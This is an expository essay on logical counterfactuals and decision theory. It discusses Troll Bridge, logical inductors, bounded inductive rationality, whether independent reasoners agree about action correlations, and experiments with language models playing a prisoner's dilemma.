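Early bets may also decide which equilibrium the players reach. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each would like the other to swerve. Suppose a wealthy trader in one driver's market makes swerving look bad on even days, and a trader in the other driver's market does the same on odd days. Each driver learns to swerve on the days when the other goes straight. The pattern plausibly continues after the traders run out of money, because a driver who explores going straight on one of those days crashes.

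### Exploring predictably

*Predictable Exploration* proposes letting other players foresee exploration, so that an agent learns what happens when it reliably takes an action. But if the agent's own inductor can also foresee the exploration, its credences conditional on the action not taken become unreliable again. And an opponent who foresees that the agent will cooperate can defect.

For the second difficulty, the post suggests exploring policies instead of single actions. Its example is NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from its opponent. If B becomes 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate and NicerBot foresees this, NicerBot also becomes 10 points more likely to cooperate. B loses an extra 0.1c on average and receives an extra 0.1b, so B gains. For the first difficulty, the post suggests policy selection, in which an early state of the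 inductor makes the choice.

NicerBot does not get every opponent to cooperate. An exploring agent like Garrabrant's would still defect against NicerBot, because the actions the agent takes while exploring do not affect NicerBot's estimate. A shrewder opponent might defect on purpose until A offered a more generous policy.

A commenter on the post describes exploration as cutting logical links. When an agent explores, whatever was predicting it no longer can, and the agent then treats anything still correlated with its action as an effect of that action. This is useful in matching pennies, where the agent wants to be unpredictable, but in the prisoner's dilemma it destroys the link that makes cooperation worthwhile.

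### The troll under the bridge

Reasoning about exploration can also mislead an agent whose experience has been good. In *Troll Bridge*, a post that credits its results to Eisenstat, an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely, 0 for not crossing and −10 if a troll blows up the bridge while it crosses. The troll does so if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", which for an exploring agent means crossing because it is exploring or because its axioms are inconsistent.

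The agent could cross safely whenever it chose to, but it can apparently prove that it should not. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which states that if a system can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true", it can prove the claim itself. Here the claim is "if the agent crosses, it gets −10":

1. Suppose the agent has a proof of the claim and crosses anyway.
2. It expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it did not cross because crossing looked better.
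3. It must have crossed because it was exploring or because its axioms are inconsistent.
4. In both cases the troll blows up the bridge. So if the claim is provable, it is true.
5. The agent can follow this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the claim.

According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent that uses a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time before it finds this proof and stops. From then on it crosses only when exploring, and the bridge blows up every time. Its low credence in a safe crossing is accurate for these exploratory crossings but gives no information about crossings made by choice. The size of the loss does not matter. In a related version, the agent refuses to cross even if it would lose only a millionth of a point in an explosion.

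Paul Christiano doubted the proof and suggested checking what happens when a trader with 90% of the initial wealth trades to make the agent cross. Step 2 assumes that the agent's expectations follow the proof. If the wealthy trader can keep the expected value of crossing high, the agent may cross by choice despite the proof, in which case the argument fails.

*passing troll bridge* follows up this suggestion, using payoffs of 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for an explosion and 0.5 for staying. It concludes that an inductor whose prices jump to 1 as soon as a sentence is proved will probably stop crossing. The standard inductor may stop too, because a small trader with a proof can overwhelm the wealthy one, as in the $10 case.

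The post then limits how many shares a trader can trade at once. A wealthy trader buys "the crossing succeeds" whenever its price falls below 51 cents, which keeps the expected value of crossing above 0.505. The agent crosses in every round except some exploration rounds, and the trader profits because most crossings succeed. The argument depends on an unproved result about gamblers with unequal wealth and on the assumption that proofs do not arrive in a biased order. The modified algorithm is technically not a logical inductor, but according to the post it keeps all the good properties that Garrabrant and colleagues proved. If so, those properties do not determine what a reasoner should expect from crossing.

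*Musings on Exploration* considers Troll Bridge unfair, because a troll that punishes experiments could defeat almost any agent that learns from them. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) disagrees, because an agent that only learns from experience can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic, whereas the proof stops an agent regardless of its initial beliefs. The post accepts that an agent could avoid this by respecting proofs more loosely, but considers that unprincipled, since in other cases a looser connection to logic only makes credences worse.

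### Testing promises instead of credences

Cancelling bets on untaken actions leaves the credences behind them untested, but settling those bets can be worse. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* gives a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box, $10 or nothing in the closed box, and a perfect predictor. One trader thinks the contents do not depend on the agent's choice. If the market gives each choice a probability of 1/2, this trader expects $5 from taking only the closed box and $6 from taking both. A second trader correctly expects $10 from taking only the closed box and $1 from taking both.

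With refunds, the second trader is right whichever choice the agent makes. Without them, the market has to assign a value to the choice the agent didn't take. If the agent takes the closed box and finds $10, a market dominated by the first trader's view will set the payoff for taking both at $11. The second trader then loses its bet that taking both pays $1, even though it understood the predictor better.

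Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the problem by leaving the rewards of untaken actions undefined. In each round their agent chooses an action and estimates its reward. It considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and promises a reward for taking it. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

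- Its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting it only if its total shortfall in these tests grows without limit.

An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis bids its promised reward, up to the amount it can afford. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the action and collects the reward. Small allowances let hypotheses that are short of money bid again later.

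In the $5 and $10 case, following the hypothesis "take $10 and get a utility of 1" always yields the promised utility. The agent can therefore reject this hypothesis only finitely many times and must earn an average utility of 1, which requires taking the $10 in nearly every round. A pessimistic hypothesis about the $10 cannot prevent this, because a hypothesis can win the auction only if its promised reward is high. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that these agents learn to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

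They prove that two such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. More generally, their long-run pattern of play can come arbitrarily close to any pattern that gives each player more than it could guarantee for itself. In the game with b = 3 and c = 1, a player can guarantee 0 by defecting. The theory therefore allows steady cooperation, which is worth 2 to each player, but doesn't predict it, because it also allows almost constant defection.

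The tests do not isolate how one program's output depends on the other's. Suppose A and B cooperate in nearly every game, and A considers the hypothesis "defect and get 2.1". A must keep testing this hypothesis, and cooperation lasts only if the tests keep paying less than 2.1 on average. Defecting pays 3 when B cooperates and 0 when B defects, so B has to defect in more than 30% of these tests in the long run. Whether B's defections coincide with A's tests that often can depend on how the two agents schedule their tests.

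Oesterheld and colleagues also explain why a true belief about an untaken action can be useless. Suppose one option always pays 1/2, and another pays 1 if the agent does not choose it and 0 if it does. An agent that takes the first option could truthfully say that the second would have paid 1 by its stated rule, but the agent would get 0 if it switched. Their theory does not require such a belief, but it also provides no Δ, since it estimates only the reward of the action the agent chooses.

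### What a measured Δ reflects

The player and its imitator show how much depends on the way a reasoner gathers and groups its data. Suppose A usually cooperates in the first 1,000 games and usually defects in the next 1,000, exploring the other action 2% of the time. B always does what A usually does in that period. The combined record is:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 980 | 20 |
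| A defects | 20 | 980 |

Ignoring the dates gives Δ = 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. A logical inductor's credences take the period into account, and within each period Δ is 0. The value 0.96 measures how B responds to A's habits, while 0 measures how B responds to departures from them. With b = 3 and c = 1, A should cooperate if Δ is 0.96 and defect if it is 0.

A defender of the lower figure can argue that A chooses one action at a time and B has already made its prediction. A defender of the higher figure can reply that A's reasoning determines its habit and B's prediction tracks that reasoning. More games of the same kind will not settle the disagreement, because both sides already accept the full record of games.

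Changing how A explores would show how much Δ depends on the method. If Δ stays the same whether or not B can foresee A's exploration, it can reasonably be attributed to the programs. For the imitator, Δ would rise from 0 to 1 if B could foresee the exploration. The earlier series of games with a Δ of 0.8 avoids this problem, because both programs' outputs varied without any exploration and A did not use Δ to choose. When a player does use Δ to choose, its choices also determine which evidence about Δ it collects.

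## Whether different reasoners would come to agree

Two reasoners who disagree about a theorem or a program's output can wait for the answer, but a disagreement about Δ may never be settled this way, because one of Δ's two terms concerns an action that the player never takes. Martín Soto argues that even very capable agents could therefore agree on all the mathematics they can check and still have different values of Δ.

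### Same predictions, different Δ

Soto distinguishes a reasoner's checkable predictions from the heuristics that produce them. Reasoners learn from experience to favor heuristics that correctly predict which theorems hold and what programs output. Many sets of heuristics might do this equally well, yet they could lead to different predictions about a question that never gets an answer.

For example, suppose that A and B share a routine that has defected in every game so far. One reasoner uses the heuristic that B does whatever the shared routine does, and another uses the heuristic that B always defects. Both predict every output correctly. But given that A cooperates, the first heuristic implies that B cooperates too, while the second implies that B still defects, so the first reasoner has a Δ of 1 and the second has a Δ of 0.

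Soto distinguishes this from the weaker worry that reasoners may have different information. For instance, Bob might be wrongly convinced that Alice will defect because he has not yet learned some fact about Alice's code. Such mistakes can last a long time, even in a logical inductor. But they resemble ordinary ignorance, and Soto expects powerful agents to end up with almost the same credences about checkable facts.

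The stronger worry is about reasoners who agree on those facts but use different internal heuristics. Soto calls their conditional credences subjective in the narrow sense that no set of true answers exists to check them all against. The credences may therefore depend on features of the reasoner that experience has done little to shape. Mathematics itself isn't subjective in this sense.

### Alice and Bob

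In Soto's main example, Alice and Bob are agents that can read each other's code but cannot work out what it will output. Alice considers a commitment that might make cooperation easier. Using heuristics learned from other algorithms, she finds patterns in Bob's code that suggest he would react badly, so she does not commit. Bob has thought about the same commitment and concluded that he would have reciprocated. They end up not cooperating.

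Suppose Alice's credence that Bob will reciprocate, given that she commits, is 0.2, and Bob's is 0.9. Alice never commits, so they never see a result that counts against either number. Both may even have correctly predicted what would happen. They can repeat the episode indefinitely, losing the gains from cooperation each time, and neither will have a reason to change its heuristics.

Talking may not help different reasoners agree. Alice could promise to cooperate if Bob says a certain word. Bob then knows for certain that Alice's program outputs this promise, but he still has to judge what the program will do after he says the word. That is another conditional question, and his heuristics may lead him to a different answer from Alice's. Proof-based cooperation, like FairBot's, has a similar difficulty, because an agent that relies on heuristics first has to judge whether rewriting itself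 to use proofs would turn out well. Humans can coordinate by talking, which Soto attributes to similar brains, a socially learned language and a long history of selection for coordination, but two unrelated agents may share none of these.

### The case for convergence

A reasoner does not know in advance which condition will come true, so it uses the same heuristics for both. Whichever one does, the result tests the heuristics behind both credences. Seeing other pairs of programs in which a shared routine cooperates would correct the reasoner who thought that B always defects. Outcomes therefore test conditional credences indirectly, as long as heuristics that work on one question also work on similar ones. Soto thinks experience strongly supports some of these heuristics, such as the belief that a near-copy of an agent will do what the agent does.

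Reasoners would converge if a small core of heuristics were the most efficient way to predict all of mathematics, since every capable agent would eventually find it. Soto doubts that any finite core could do this, because new successful traders that value conditional bets differently probably keep appearing in a logical inductor forever. A core that works only up to some level of complexity would be enough if it were small enough for all powerful agents to find and covered those agents' own behavior. A very good heuristic estimator, of the kind the Alignment Research Center is looking for, would be evidence that such a core exists. Soto guesses that there is no clear core and that extra heuristics bring gradual improvements.

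The main reason to doubt that reasoners would agree is that the number of conditional questions may grow much faster than the evidence. If programs differ in 10 yes/no features, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and a reasoner who has seen 10,000 results has about ten for each on average. With 30 features there are more than a billion combinations, so even a million results would leave almost all untested. The reasoner then depends almost entirely on how well its heuristics generalize.

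Soto is mildly optimistic and puts the chance that superintelligences fail to coordinate for this reason at 20%. The estimate is based on intuition and assumes that coordination is their only objective. It leaves out other obstacles, such as commitment races, in which each agent rushes to commit before the others do. The 20% is also not the probability that their values of Δ differ, because agents can disagree about Δ and still cooperate. With b = 3 and c = 1, for example, agents with values of 0.5 and 0.7 both cooperate.

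### Ways to settle a disagreement

Two players may report different values of Δ without disagreeing. A reader asked Soto for an example in which the two players in a prisoner's dilemma differ about their correlation, and Soto replied that the players are asking different questions. One asks how B's output depends on A's, and the other asks how A's depends on B's. The same credences can give different answers to these two questions.

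Soto therefore considers two agents who have to make one decision together. Both follow evidential decision theory, and they are deciding whether to do a favor for a distant third agent in the hope that it will do one for them. Soto assumes that the third agent is too complex for either of them to compute its choice. Researchers have disagreed about a similar case. Some think that if people spent a few resources on making paperclips, this would be good evidence that a distant paperclip-maximizing AI would spend a few on human happiness, while others think it would be very weak evidence.

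One member of the coalition, the optimist, has a credence of 0.9 that the distant agent helps if the coalition helps, and 0.3 if the coalition does not. The other, the skeptic, thinks the correlation is very weak. Soto gives no numbers for the skeptic, so suppose the skeptic's credences are 0.6 and 0.5.

**Averaging credences.** The simplest method is to average the members' credences. The coalition can average the conditional credences directly, or it can average the credences in the four possible pairs of actions and calculate the conditional credences from those averages. The result of the second procedure also depends on how likely each member thinks the coalition is to help.

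| | Third agent helps, if coalition helps | Third agent helps, if coalition refuses | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Skeptic | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average of conditional credences | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Average over pairs (optimist 80% sure of helping, skeptic 20%) | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Average over pairs (optimist 20% sure of helping, skeptic 80%) | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

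If doing the favor loses the coalition 1 and the return favor gains it 3, the coalition should help when Δ is above 1/3. The recommendation in the last row differs from the one in the two rows above it, although the members' conditional credences are the same in all three. Averaging also gives a careless guess as much weight as a careful estimate. The members could combine the heuristics behind their numbers instead, but they would then have to decide how much each heuristic had contributed.

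**Comparing track records.** Soto prefers to test the heuristics on other mathematical questions, ones that the agents can check but have no stake in. Suppose they find 1,000 pairs of programs for which the optimist's heuristics again give 0.9 and 0.3, and the skeptic's again give 0.6 and 0.5. In 500 pairs the first program helps, and the other helps in 80% of these. In the remaining 500 the first program refuses, and the other helps in 45%. The average squared errors are:

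| | First program helps | First program refuses | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.220 |
| Skeptic | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.225 |

If the coalition defers to the member with the better overall record, it adopts the optimist's Δ of 0.6. If it takes each term from the member who predicted that term better, Δ is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. It could also ignore both members and use the frequencies, which give 0.80 − 0.45, or 0.35. All three values favor helping, but a different set of test pairs might give a value that doesn't. The method doesn't specify which pairs to use, and it depends on the assumption that heuristics that work on simple programs also work on a much more complex agent.

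If both members reason like logical inductors, they can pool their traders. The quicker way is to combine the bets of the most successful traders from each market. But a trader may have grown rich only because the other traders in its market predicted poorly. The more thorough way is to run a single inductor from the beginning, with both sets of traders, the average of their starting weights, and every theorem that either member has seen, so that all the traders compete directly. This takes far more computation, and the quicker way loses little if the two members have specialized in unrelated areas of mathematics.

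The four credences alone don't determine what the merged inductor will conclude. In the simplest case, one trader holds the optimist's view, another holds the skeptic's, and they start with equal weight, so the first prices are 0.75 and 0.40, the same as the direct average. After that, Δ depends on which trader makes money on other bets, which depends on the theorems that arrive and when the members stop the market. Δ also depends on how the members formed the merger. If a third colleague joins later, the newcomer gets half of the starting weight if the members average the existing merger with the newcomer, but only a third if they restart with all three together.

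Running the market for longer can also defeat its purpose, because the members may need an advanced heuristic to judge what follows from a condition, and they may only be able to learn it from evidence that also shows the condition to be false. Soto thinks merging is probably impractical but still the best anyone can hope for, and gives only a small credence to the existence of an objective criterion.

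### Correlation that comes from the prior

Even a merged reasoner has to start with some credences. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose starting credences are about whole universes. Each universe specifies the behavior of everything in it, including the agent itself and other agents. The agent learns about its universe from its own actions as well as its observations.

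The agent has prior credence w(π) that it follows policy π and w(ν) that its environment is ν. If its credence in every combination is just w(π) × w(ν), its beliefs are decoupled, and its actions give it no evidence about which environment it is in. If it gives some combinations more credence than this product, such as those in which another agent follows the same policy, its beliefs are coupled, and its actions can then be evidence about what other agents are doing.

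In their main example, two agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1, and each cares only about the current round. They are exact copies but do not know it. Each starts with a credence of α that the other is a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same distribution. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn at random would have defected in every round so far, against an opponent who also defected. If the agents are copies, a single draw explains a history of mutual defection, which has probability m. If they are independent, it takes two draws, with probability m². After such a history, the credence that they are copies is

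α / (α + (1 − α)m).

This is also Δ, since the agents' actions are certain to match if they are copies and are unrelated otherwise. The agents cooperate once Δ exceeds 1/2. Suppose m is 0.6 after one round and 0.4 after two, and would eventually level off at 0.2 because a fifth of policies never stop defecting.

| α | Δ at the start | After 1 round of defection | After 2 rounds | After endless defection |
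|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

With α = 0.3, the agents defect twice and then cooperate forever, while with α = 0.1 they always defect. If two observers, one with each prior, watch the same endless series of mutual defections, both become practically certain of every next move. But one has a Δ of 0.68 and the other 0.36, and more data of this kind would never make them agree.

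Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α on grounds of simplicity. A universe with two identical agents takes only about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They use a Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to universes that shorter programs can generate, and prove that this prior is coupled whatever programming language is used to measure length. But the language affects how strong the coupling is. If one language needs ten more bits than another to describe the copies, which is little more than one character of text, the odds that the agents are copies fall by a factor of 1,024. This could lower α from 0.51 to 0.001.

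The theory guarantees that agents approach an equilibrium with a shared standard for judging unchosen actions if they all start with the same mixture of universes as their prior, but it does not explain how separately built agents would come to share that prior. Without a shared prior, it guarantees only that each agent responds well to its own beliefs. The idealized agents also consult the same oracle, an uncomputable source of answers that contains a consistent set of predictions about all of them. Meulemans and colleagues list the shared oracle as a limitation and leave agreement without one to future work.

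### Language models given a similarity score

Experiments with existing AI systems give more practical evidence on whether different reasoners respond alike to the same information. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, again with b = 2 and c = 1. They gave each model a similarity score from 0% to 100% for how similarly the two players reason when they face the same strategic problem. They also told it that each player was independently trying to maximize its own points and that both could see the score. They collected ten decisions from each model at each score.

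With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, the models behaved very differently from one another:

- Six models always defected at 0%, cooperated more as the score rose, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.
- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, including 100%.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in 70% of its decisions, and not at all at the highest scores.
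- GPT-4o mixed the two actions at every score, with a slow rise in cooperation.

Part of the variation comes from how the models interpreted the score. With an earlier prompt, which described the players only as "X% similar", the models' written reasoning contained at least three incompatible interpretations. Some differences remained after the researchers rewrote the prompt. In many responses, the model treated 60% as the chance that the other player makes the same choice, and assumed that the other player otherwise defects. Then p is 0.6 and q is 0, so Δ is 0.6 and cooperation is better. In a few responses, the model assumed that the other player otherwise does the opposite. Then p is 0.6 and q is 0.4, so Δ is only 0.2 and defection is better.

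The models also agreed to some extent. When the researchers increased the benefit of cooperating, which lowers the Δ needed to justify it, three of the five models they retested switched to cooperation at much lower scores. GPT-5.4 mini still never cooperated.

The models were less careful about where a similarity score came from. Kundu and colleagues told them that the score was based on one of ten sets of questions or tasks, two of which consisted of random die rolls and coin tosses. Only two of the five models recognized that scores from the random tasks were noise, and even these two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. In another experiment, the models rated each other's similarity from their answers and reasoning. The ratings depended more on which model was judging than on which model it judged. On a set of very hard academic questions, the models often gave different answers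 but still rated each other as highly similar. In the game, each player got 1 point if both defected and 2 if both cooperated. The models averaged 1.62 points when they played using these ratings and 1.02 when the score measured how often their answers matched.

These experiments measure cooperation, not credences, so they cannot show whether the models agree about Δ. At a score of 100%, GPT-5.4 mini reasoned that both players would make the same choice and that they would defect. It may have had a Δ close to 1 but given it no weight, as causal decision theory recommends. Two models can therefore cooperate at very different rates with the same credences, or at the same rate with different credences.

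### A direct test

A better test of convergence would ask for the credences themselves. Researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Write many pairs of programs with varying amounts of shared code, all too slow for the reasoners to run within their compute budget.
2. Give the same pairs to reasoners that different groups have built independently. Ask each reasoner how likely A is to cooperate, and how likely B is to cooperate given each of A's possible actions.
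3. Run the programs, and score each reasoner's credence for the condition that came true.
4. For the condition that did not come true, compare the reasoners' credences with one another.

Suppose two reasoners score equally well and their credences differ by an average of 0.05 where the condition came true. If they also differ by about 0.05 where it did not, their heuristics give similar results for untaken actions as well. If they differ by 0.3 there, they disagree in the way that motivates Soto's stronger worry. A large difference between reasoners with poor scores would mean much less, because one of them might lack information.

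Pairs in which A's action is fairly predictable would be the most informative, because Kosoy's results already imply that when nobody can predict it, the best efficient estimators will usually agree about both conditions. The reasoners should also have as little common origin as possible. Language models trained on overlapping text might agree only because they learned the same habits, which would not show that good reasoning leads to their answers. Approximations to logical inductors or heuristic estimators would make useful comparisons.

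Researchers could then repeat the test with more capable reasoners. If disagreement about the untaken actions shrank as the scores improved, this would support the idea of a common core of heuristics. If the disagreement stayed at 0.3 while the scores approached the best possible, learning more mathematics would not be enough to make reasoners agree about Δ.
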